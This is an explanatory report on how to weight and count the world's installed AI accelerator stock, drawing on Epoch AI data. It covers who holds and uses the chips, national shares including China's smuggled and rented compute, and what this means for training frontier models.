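speed = the smaller of (peak operations) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Up to 74 operations per byte, memory limits both chips, and an H20 is worth 1.19 H100s. The two chips are equal at 88 operations per byte. At 300, the H20 runs at its peak rate but memory still limits the H100, so an H20 is worth 0.29 of an H100. From about 590 upwards, both chips run at their peak rates, and an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100. The model leaves out software and communication between chips, so these are ratios of upper limits.

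This makes the share of any fleet with many H20s unusually sensitive to the choice of weight. Suppose holder A has 100,000 H20s and holder B has 50,000 H100s.

| Weight | Holder A's share |
| --- | --- |
| None (count of chips) | 67% |
| 8-bit operations | 23% |
| Memory bandwidth | 70% |
| Rated power | 53% |
| Price when new | 46% |

A's share of the total is less than a quarter by one measure and more than two-thirds by another. Its share would still be 23% if measured in 16-bit or 4-bit operations, because both chips are from the same generation and neither has a 4-bit floating-point mode.

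The same problem affects the comparison of suppliers in China. By Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 sales there, Nvidia's H20s supplied 13% of the combined 8-bit computing power of H20s and Huawei chips, but 49% of their combined memory bandwidth if Huawei's older 910B has half the bandwidth of a 910C. Huawei's large lead in computing power therefore doesn't mean that its chips could generate far more tokens than Nvidia's.

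### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which Epoch AI published on 9 November 2026, introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the index as an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on the chip's computing speed, the size and bandwidth of its memory, its links to other chips and its support for short number formats.

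In the index, one GB300, the rack version of the B300, counts as eight H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but performs operations at the same rate, so measured in H100e, a GB300 is only 2.5 times an H200. Its memory bandwidth is 1.7 times the H200's.

The ratio can be so high partly because of how chips share a large model. Eight H200s in one server have 1,128 GB of memory, so a 1,000 GB model leaves 16 GB per chip to store the context of requests. A rack of 72 B300s has about 20,700 GB, so the same model leaves 274 GB per chip, or 17 times as much. With a 100 GB model, the B300 has only 2.2 times as much free memory per chip as the H200. The weight of an older chip therefore depends on the size of the model it runs. This example covers only memory capacity, and operators can also link several H200 servers over a slower network.

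Li then applied the index to all the AI chips sold to date. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to the iXBT article, these figures compare the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

Older chips lose their share of the stock much faster under the index than by 8-bit operations. If a company had 10% of the world's capacity in the second quarter of 2025 and bought nothing for a year, its share would fall to 3.8% by 8-bit operations and to 2.2% by the index. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had 50% of peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of agentic capacity. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore count 2.7 times as much in the index as all other chips do on average. The TPUv7 had another 14% of agentic capacity, and all remaining chips, including every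 H100 and H200, had 13%.

Weighting by memory bandwidth makes many old chips count for more than they do when weighted by operations, while the index makes them count for less. An H200 counts as 40% of a B300 by operations, 60% by bandwidth and 12.5% by the index. Bandwidth alone is therefore a poor substitute for the index, even though both are meant to correct for the limits of counting operations.

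The index estimates what the hardware could do and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a large Chinese language model, GB300s reached only about half of the modelled throughput. Shares wouldn't be affected if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but some chips have much better software than others.

The AA-AgentPerf benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows an even larger gap between generations. It counts how many coding agents a system can serve while answering each one fast enough. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. The requests average about 27,000 tokens, far fewer than in Epoch AI's index. Nvidia attributes the GB300's results partly to its 72-chip rack and 4-bit formats. A strict speed requirement can also exaggerate the difference, because a system that only just meets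 it can serve very few agents. Nvidia has an interest in publishing such a result, but a bigger problem for measuring shares is that both 8 and 41 could be right for their own workloads.

Growth in agentic capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the stock. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, also brings a smaller gain on the index. In Epoch AI's model, that generation's VR200 scores 2.2 times as high as a GB300.

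### Quality weights and age weights

H100e and the Inference Performance Index are quality weights, which compare the performance of different chip models. An age weight is the proportion of its original output that a chip still delivers at a given age. National accountants need age weights for machines that wear out gradually. A working accelerator does about as many operations per second in its fifth year as in its first, so its age weight stays close to 1 until it fails or its owner retires it. For a whole vintage, the age weight is close to the proportion of chips still in service.

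Old accelerators lose value mainly because newer ones can do more for the money. The quality weight already includes that difference, so using the fall in price as an age weight, by multiplying a chip's H100e by its depreciated value, counts the difference twice.

Suppose holder A has 100,000 four-year-old A100s and holder B has 12,500 new B200s. Each fleet has about 31,500 H100e, so each holder has half the computing power. An analyst who also reduces the A100s' weight by 30% for each year of age would count them as only 7,600 H100e. A's share would fall from 50% to 19%, although all its chips still run at full speed.

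Epoch AI avoids this mistake in its estimate of the installed stock of Nvidia GPUs. It uses its assumed fall in prices only to convert revenue into chip counts, and it removes failed chips in a separate step. It counts every surviving chip at its full rate of operations.

The choice of reference chip doesn't affect any chip's share, old or new. Measuring everything in B200s instead of H100s would divide every total by 2.5.

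### How quickly a generation loses its share

Old chips lose their share of the stock mainly because owners keep adding new ones. The table is based on Epoch AI's series for Nvidia, weighted by 16-bit operations, and shows the three largest generations: Volta (the V100), Ampere (the A100) and Hopper (the H100 and its relatives). It omits smaller contributors such as the older Pascal generation, which still had 2% at the end of 2020.

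| Share of installed Nvidia computing power, end of year | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | 0% |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | 0% |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | 0% |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Ampere's share fell by two-thirds during 2024, but the computing power of the installed Ampere chips fell by only about 7%. Epoch AI finds that a generation usually drops below half of the total around four years after its introduction.

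Hopper lost its majority sooner, falling to 41% of Nvidia's cumulative sales by the end of September 2025, about three years after the H100 reached the market. Those sales totaled about 10.7 million H100e, after the correction to Amazon's figures in the world total. Blackwell chips made up roughly 5.8 million and Ampere chips about 0.5 million, leaving 4.4 million for Hopper. This calculation ignores the lag between sale and deployment, so Hopper's share of the chips actually running was somewhat higher.

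By mid-2026, Blackwell accounted for half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold, including those of Nvidia's rivals. Cumulative sales were about 12.3 million H100e in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's data, and 2.6-fold growth would bring them to 32 million a year later. Hopper's 4.4 million H100e would be about 14% of that total. The remaining 36% would be almost entirely chips from other suppliers, such as Google's TPUs. These shares combine figures from different editions of the data, so they could be off by several percentage points.

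The mix of chips in annual sales differs greatly from the mix in the installed stock. In the last quarter of 2025, the H100 and H200 accounted for only 1% of the spending in Epoch AI's series on performance per dollar, while the GB300 accounted for 53%. An estimate of the installed mix based on that quarter's sales would leave out almost all of the Hopper chips that data centres were still using.

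### Choosing a weight for the question

For training, peak operations are the best simple weight. Training processes large batches of data at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, so an H20 is worth much closer to 0.15 of an H100 than to 1.19. The 8-bit rate suits comparisons of recent chips, but a series that goes back to the V100 should use 16-bit operations throughout, because the 8-bit rule halves the V100's weight. Neither rate measures how well chips communicate with each other, which matters when thousands of them train one model.

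No single weight is best for all inference, so the analyst first has to specify the workload. The Inference Performance Index suits agents that use large models and long contexts. Memory bandwidth is a reasonable weight for generating text with few requests at a time, if all the chips use HBM and the model fits comfortably in their memory. Reading long prompts takes many operations per byte, so peak operations are a better weight for that. For a fleet with many H20s, a share calculated with one inference weight is hard to interpret unless the analyst also gives the share by operations.

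The prices buyers actually paid, unadjusted for speed, are the right weights for questions about spending. But a company's share of spending is a poor guide to its share of capability, especially when companies bought at different times. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance bought by an average dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, changing little until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell. At the average rate, if one company spent $1 billion in 2023 and a rival spent the same amount in 2025, the first would have only 31% of their combined performance.

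The supplier matters as well as the date. By the prices and peak rates used above, Google's TPUv7 provides 2.8 times as much computing power per dollar as a B200. The gap can be smaller in tests on actual models. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that TPUv7s delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in 8-bit inference with one model. Part of the difference between these figures may come from price, since outside customers probably pay more for TPUs than Google does.

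Rated power is the natural weight for questions about electricity, but it covers only the chips. A data centre draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its accelerators, according to Epoch AI, because the servers, network and building also use electricity.

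## Assigning the stock to holders, users and countries

After choosing a weight for each chip, an analyst can divide the total among the companies that hold the chips. Few of these companies publish how many they own, so for its AI Chip Owners data, Epoch AI starts from its estimates of each supplier's sales and works out who bought the chips.

### From sales to holdings

In-house chips are the easiest to assign. Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon up to the end of 2025, because neither company appears to have sold any to outsiders by then. It credits all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD, it relies mainly on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of the units of the company's main accelerator in 2024 and Microsoft bought about 30%.

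Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because it has many customers and reaches many of them through server makers. Its executives regularly disclose how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest buyers, but which companies they count changes. In mid-2025 they put the share of "large cloud service providers" at about 50%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, they put the share of "hyperscalers" at slightly over 50%. Epoch AI takes the first term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to mean those four plus Meta. On that reading, the large buyers' share had fallen, since five companies now accounted for little more than four had before.

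These disclosures limit the size of the group but don't show how much each member bought. Two analyst estimates provide those figures. Bloomberg's analysts split Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025, and Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each company bought in 2024. The last two columns give the shares Epoch AI settled on.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
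| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 5% | 7 to 8% |

The 2025 column matters most because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power that year as in 2024. It also has the weakest support, because both analyst splits date from January 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI extended them to the rest of the year using Nvidia's disclosures, press reports of large orders and the companies' capital spending.

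Estimating Oracle's purchases takes a lot of judgement. Oracle spent about half as much capital as Meta, which would suggest that it accounted for 6% of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI raised that to 7 to 8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends nearly all its capital on equipment. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025. About 250,000 H100e were running at Stargate Abilene, its largest site, by September, so roughly half of its purchases would have gone there, which is plausible.

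### Meta's holding, step by step

The Bloomberg and Omdia figures for Meta's share of Nvidia's total revenue average about 9.5%. Data-centre sales made up 88% of that revenue in 2024, and Meta presumably bought no gaming GPUs, so its share of data-centre revenue was 9.5%/0.88, or about 11%.

Epoch AI then compared this share with Meta's capital spending, which reached $72 billion in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up less of Meta's spending in 2025 than in 2024, which seems wrong for a company expanding in AI. At 13 to 14%, it would have made up slightly more, so Epoch AI chose about 13%.

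The evidence for the increase is not strong. A second model, which uses Meta's capital spending to estimate what it could have paid Nvidia, gives 11% for 2025. On the other hand, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. That would have been about 12.5% of Hopper sales, but Meta never confirmed buying them.

The next step turns a share of revenue into a share of chips. Hyperscalers pay an estimated 5 to 10% less than other large customers. If discounted buyers make up a proportion h of the market and their discount is d, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

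(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at one half, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Nvidia had sold about 4.7 million H100e by the end of 2024 and more than 13 million by the end of 2025, so it sold at least 8.3 million in 2025. Meta's 13% share of that is 1.08 million, or about 1.1 million after the discount. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 600,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the start of 2025, which brings the total to a little over 1.7 million. The full model gives 1.84 million, with a 90% interval from 1.42 million to 2.37 million. AMD chips add about 460,000, for a total of 2.3 million H100e.

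If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, its holding would be about 170,000 H100e smaller. That difference is less than 1% of the world total, so uncertainty about the increase hardly affects Meta's share of the stock.

### Holdings estimated from data centres

For two companies, Epoch AI uses data-centre capacity instead of a share of Nvidia's revenue. CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI converted the added megawatts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and got 781,000 H100e in operation. Renting out that fleet at typical prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed bring its holding to about 852,000 H100e.

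xAI, the AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e in its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres in Memphis. This figure mostly covers chips already running, so dividing it by cumulative sales understates xAI's share slightly.

Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company controls them. For example, it credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Epoch AI advises against using the data to value anyone's assets.

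### Who held the stock at the end of 2025

The table divides the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Google leads by a wide margin. The row for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the five hyperscalers' 71% minus the shares of Google and Meta, and the last row is the world total minus all the rows above it.

| Holder | Million H100e | Share of cumulative sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
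| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 | 35% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases only | 1.1 | 5% |
| All others | 3.3 | 17% |

Google's TPUs amount to about 3.7 million H100e, three quarters of its holding. Its Nvidia chips amount to 1.2 million H100e, about 9% of what Nvidia has sold. Counting only Nvidia chips would rank Google behind Meta.

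The last row combines many holders. According to Epoch AI, the largest part is probably the dozens of "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The row also includes companies that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. Companies own most of these projects, so they overlap with the neoclouds and are not a separate group of state holders.

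These estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its analysis of hyperscalers because the data were not final. Assigning chips to holders will be harder for 2026 because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom. Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of them to arrive during the year, or 10 to 20% of TPU production. Crediting those chips to Google would overstate its holding and miss most of Anthropic's.

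### Why totals for the hyperscalers differ

Epoch AI has published several figures for the hyperscalers' combined share, from about 60% to 71%. The figures differ in the chips they include, their dates and how precisely they are worded.

| Published figure | Chips in the total | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 60% | Nvidia only | End of 2025 |
| 63% | All main suppliers | First quarter of 2024 |
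| Over two-thirds | All main suppliers | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Over 70% | All main suppliers | End of 2025 |
| 71% | All main suppliers | Fourth quarter of 2025 |

The last three rows show the same estimate. "Over two-thirds" comes from the headline of an analysis that gives 71% in its text, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) rounds it to "over 70%". The 63% figure is the same five companies' share almost two years earlier.

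The lowest figure, "around 60%", leaves out in-house chips, all of which belong to Google and Amazon. Sixty percent of Nvidia's 13 million H100e is about 8 million. Adding 3.7 million for TPUs, 0.9 million for Trainium2 and roughly 0.8 million for AMD chips gives 13.4 million, or 67% of the world total. These additions account for 7 of the 11 percentage points between 60% and 71%, and rounding in the lowest figure may account for the rest.

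The hyperscalers' share also depends on whether Oracle is counted, and some writers leave it out. Oracle held about 0.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, judging by its estimated share of Nvidia's sales. The other four had about 67%, so "about two-thirds" could be an exact figure for four companies or a rough one for five.

Revisions to the data affect individual hyperscalers' shares more than their combined share. When Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips in March 2026, its estimate of Amazon's holding fell by about 0.7 million H100e. On the old figures, Amazon's share would be about three percentage points higher. The five hyperscalers' combined share of the world total would be 72% instead of 71%, a small change because the cut lowered both their holding and the total.

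### From holders to users

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading AI developers could use for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates include any capacity that sat idle.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Its own disclosures of power capacity |
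| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's holding and an estimated split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's holding and an estimated split |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Capacity of the Colossus data centres |

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the computing power in operation, assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold. All five are American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that the data do not yet cover Chinese developers, but that these five probably had the most computing power in the world.

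OpenAI's figure has the best evidence behind it because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents Nvidia chips in the same mix that Nvidia sold a few months earlier. One megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s, or enough B200s in 72-chip racks to supply about 1,210 H100e. As Blackwell chips arrived, OpenAI's computing power therefore grew 17-fold in two years, while its power capacity grew 9.5-fold.

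A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The biggest risk to the estimate is that the gigawatts refer to whole data centres, including cooling, instead of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. If it is true, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo to investors from its competitor OpenAI, which had a motive to make its own lead look large. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even smaller fleet. But the bill covers the whole year and the power figure only its last day, so both numbers can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Two Amazon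 campuses also appear to have supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Anthropic rents TPUs and Nvidia chips as well, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

### Google's holding and Google DeepMind's capacity

Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, but its AI laboratory could use less than a third as much. Epoch AI derives the second figure from the first in three steps.

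Only about 69% of Google's chips were running, because it had bought many of them in the previous few months. That leaves 3.4 million H100e. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning served Google Cloud in 2025. The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to outsiders, such as Anthropic, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI credits DeepMind with 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which also powers search and advertising:

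3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = 1.57 million H100e

This is almost the same as the published median of 1.58 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 35% and 57% are largely guesswork, and uncertainty about them accounts for most of the interval's width. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training and research alone used about 40% of Google's computing power. If that is right, adding the computing power that runs Gemini for the public could raise DeepMind's share above half.

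Epoch AI uses the same method for Meta. It estimates that about 1.7 million of the company's 2.3 million H100e were running, and assigns roughly half of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Most of the other half is used to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

The ranking of the top two developers is therefore uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetric on a ratio scale, the published intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more computing power than DeepMind.

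### Developers that rent

OpenAI ranks first in the table of users, and it rents almost all of its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. At Stargate Abilene, in Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI runs its models there. Those chips count toward Oracle's share in a table of holders.

Adding up rental contracts can double-count chips, because a company that rents chips may rent them out again under another contract. CoreWeave's largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from companies like CoreWeave to its own customers.

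Cloud companies also run developers' models on their own chips and sell access to the models. Epoch AI includes this computing power in its total for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not in its total for OpenAI, which doesn't. Including the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Excluding the equivalent chips for Anthropic would lower Anthropic's total by roughly 10%. Either change would widen OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, so the published comparison may understate that lead.

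The user of rented computing power can also change quickly. In March 2025, Colossus was the leading AI supercomputer in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), with 200,000 chips that cost $7 billion. xAI owned and used it. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI, SpaceX agreed to rent all of what is now called Colossus 1 to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. By then Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 GPUs, with about 280,000 H100e of computing power.

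SpaceX's share as a holder didn't change, but moving 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-2025 estimates of use would raise Anthropic's computing power by 24% and cut SpaceXAI's by 45%. An analyst who adds these chips to Anthropic's total also has to subtract them from SpaceXAI's.

Even Google, the largest holder, rents computing power from others. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. These GPUs probably supply about 280,000 H100e, the same as Colossus 1. They won't add to Google's holding, but Google will be able to use them while it continues to rent its own TPUs to Anthropic.

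### Countries by owner and by location

A country's share can be counted by user as well as by owner or location. Suppose Oracle installs a chip in a data centre in Southeast Asia and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The chip is American by owner, Southeast Asian by location and Chinese by user.

The Owners data assign chips to the owner's home country. By that measure, American companies held at least 78% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers held 71%, CoreWeave 4% and xAI 3%. A newer dataset, AI Chip Imports, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate which countries the chips went to. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States.

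The hyperscalers' 71% covers five companies' chips anywhere in the world, while the United States' 72% covers all chips in the country, whoever owns them, so the two figures are close only by coincidence. American companies hold 78% of the world's AI computing power, and 72% is located in the United States. This suggests that American companies keep at least 6% of the world's total abroad, although the imports data were published later and may include sales from 2026.

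An older estimate gives different national shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the United States at about 75% and China at 15% of the total performance in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers. The dataset includes only systems that the researchers found, so these shares depend on how well it covers each country.

### China's share on four bases

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 12.5%, mostly because they answer different questions.

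| What the share covers | China's share |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power that Chinese companies bought through official channels, to the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled Nvidia chips | About 9% |
| Computing power that ended up in China since 2022, from customs and production data | About 10% |
| Computing power that China can use, including chips rented abroad | About 12.5% |

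The first figure comes from Epoch AI and covers chips from Huawei, Nvidia and AMD. It fell from about 7% of cumulative sales at the end of 2024 to 5.4% a year later, according to sales estimates for Huawei and for Nvidia's China models. During 2025, official purchases more than doubled the computing power Chinese companies held, but the world total tripled. The decline could continue, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, down from about 6% in 2025.

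Smuggling accounts for most of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. These chips are already in the world total as Nvidia sales, so counting them for China moves them out of the "all others" row without changing the total. At the median, China's share rises from 5.4% to 8.7%. Across the interval, it could be from about 7% to 13%, which includes the 10% from the imports data.

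This explanation holds only if the import data include smuggled chips, which they can if Chinese customs officers record shipments that the exporting country doesn't. For example, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent entirely on chips, it would have bought about 110,000 H100e at H100 prices or 220,000 at B200 prices, a sixth to a third of the median smuggling estimate.

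The remaining gap of about one percentage point could come from different end dates or from different coverage of Chinese chipmakers. It is too small to interpret when the smuggling estimate is so uncertain.

Documented cases confirm that smuggling happens but give little indication of its scale. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At H100 prices, that is fewer than 500 chips. Larger estimates depend on court documents, trade statistics and assumptions about how many cases remain hidden. Epoch AI notes that its estimate is somewhat higher than others, although the ranges overlap.

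Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad never enter China, so neither customs data nor ownership data count them as Chinese. US export controls generally allow these rentals, subject to restrictions on customers and uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds rented computing power to domestic, imported and smuggled chips and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world total, or 2.5 million H100e.

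Subtracting Epoch AI's figures for official purchases and smuggling leaves about 0.7 million H100e for rentals. This figure is rough because it combines two sources, and ChinaTalk's lower estimate of smuggling implies more rentals. The rental market is large enough to supply either amount. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were commercially available to rent.

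Some chips are hard to place in any of these categories. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was the largest Southeast Asian importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered, and that the missing chips may have gone to China. If Chinese customers rented chips that stayed in Megaspeed's data centres, those chips belong only in the 12.5%. Any chips moved to China also belong in the estimates of smuggling and location. An analyst who estimated rentals from Megaspeed's purchases and smuggling from the missing chips would count the missing chips twice.

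## What the stock shows about who can train frontier models

To train a frontier model, a developer needs many thousands of chips running at once for weeks or months. It can only use chips that are already installed, so it is limited by how much of the installed stock's computing power it can use during the run.

Nvidia had 79% of accelerator sales by value in the first nine months of 2025, but its customers decide which models those chips train. A seller's share of revenue therefore doesn't show who can train frontier models.

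Current sales can also give the wrong idea of which chips a country's developers have. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI GPUs in 2024, and that analysts at Bernstein think its share could fall to about 8% in the coming years. The chips Nvidia has already sold will still be there. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's export models and smuggled Nvidia chips still made up about 60% of the computing power China had received from Nvidia and Huawei by the end of 2025.

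### How many chips a training run needs

The total number of operations in a training run, or its training compute, depends on four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak rate that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 160,000 H100s would finish the run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

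160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 5 × 10²⁶

That comes to 346 million H100-hours. Epoch AI's own estimate is 246 million H100-hours, costing $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. The two figures would match if xAI achieved 56% utilisation or did part of the training with faster 8-bit operations. The same 160,000 chips would then have finished in 64 days.

Either way, the run needed only a small part of the world's stock. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 6.7 million H100e were in operation at the end of March 2025, and the run's 160,000 were 2.4% of them. By the end of the year, 160,000 H100e was 1% of the world's running stock and 9% of OpenAI's capacity, so OpenAI could have done ten such runs at once.

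Grok 4 is no longer a good guide to the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if current trends continue. The training compute of the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. At the lower rate, starting from Grok 4's release, the largest run in November 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or roughly a million H100e running for 90 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, projects that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Both figures are extrapolated from a trend and don't describe any particular model.

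### Experiments and users compete for the same chips

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Before that run, researchers test designs, data and training methods, and they train some models that are never released. Epoch AI finds that developers use many times as much computing power on this work as on final runs.

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from media reports that the company used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or inference. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference.

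With these proportions, a developer needs far more chips than its final training runs use. Suppose experiments take five times as much computing power as final runs, and inference takes as much as the two together. A developer that constantly uses 160,000 H100e for final runs then needs another 800,000 for experiments and 960,000 for inference. The total is 1.92 million H100e, which is 12 times what the final runs use and slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The factor of five is an illustration, since "many times" could mean three or ten.

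A company can pause its other work for a while to train a model. With its whole fleet, OpenAI could have trained Grok 4 in about eight days, but it would have had to stop serving around a billion users. The formula therefore gives the minimum a developer needs for one run, but it is a poor guide to what a company needs to keep producing frontier models year after year.

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk estimated China's stock from the computing power it needs for training and inference. He put training at a cluster of about 128,000 H100e and inference at about 431,000. He then assumed that only 20% of the country's fleet is operating at a time, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. Training would then occupy less than 5% of the stock. The total is close to ChinaTalk's separate count from chip supply, but the match is weak evidence because the total depends heavily on the 20% assumption. Corvino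 considers 10% to 30% possible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million H100e.

### Suitable, connected and free

A share of the world's stock is a weak guide to the ability to train frontier models because it includes chips that a developer couldn't use for a large training run. These chips may be unsuitable for training, too far apart or busy with other work.

A chip's suitability for training depends partly on its software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will train on domestic ones, at extra cost, only when they can't get others. DeepSeek's plans are consistent with this. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China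 AI Data Center* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a new site in Inner Mongolia. That is the same number of chips as in the Grok 4 example, but Epoch AI's projections for another site imply that a 950DT is worth only about half an H100, so the computing power would be about 80,000 H100e.

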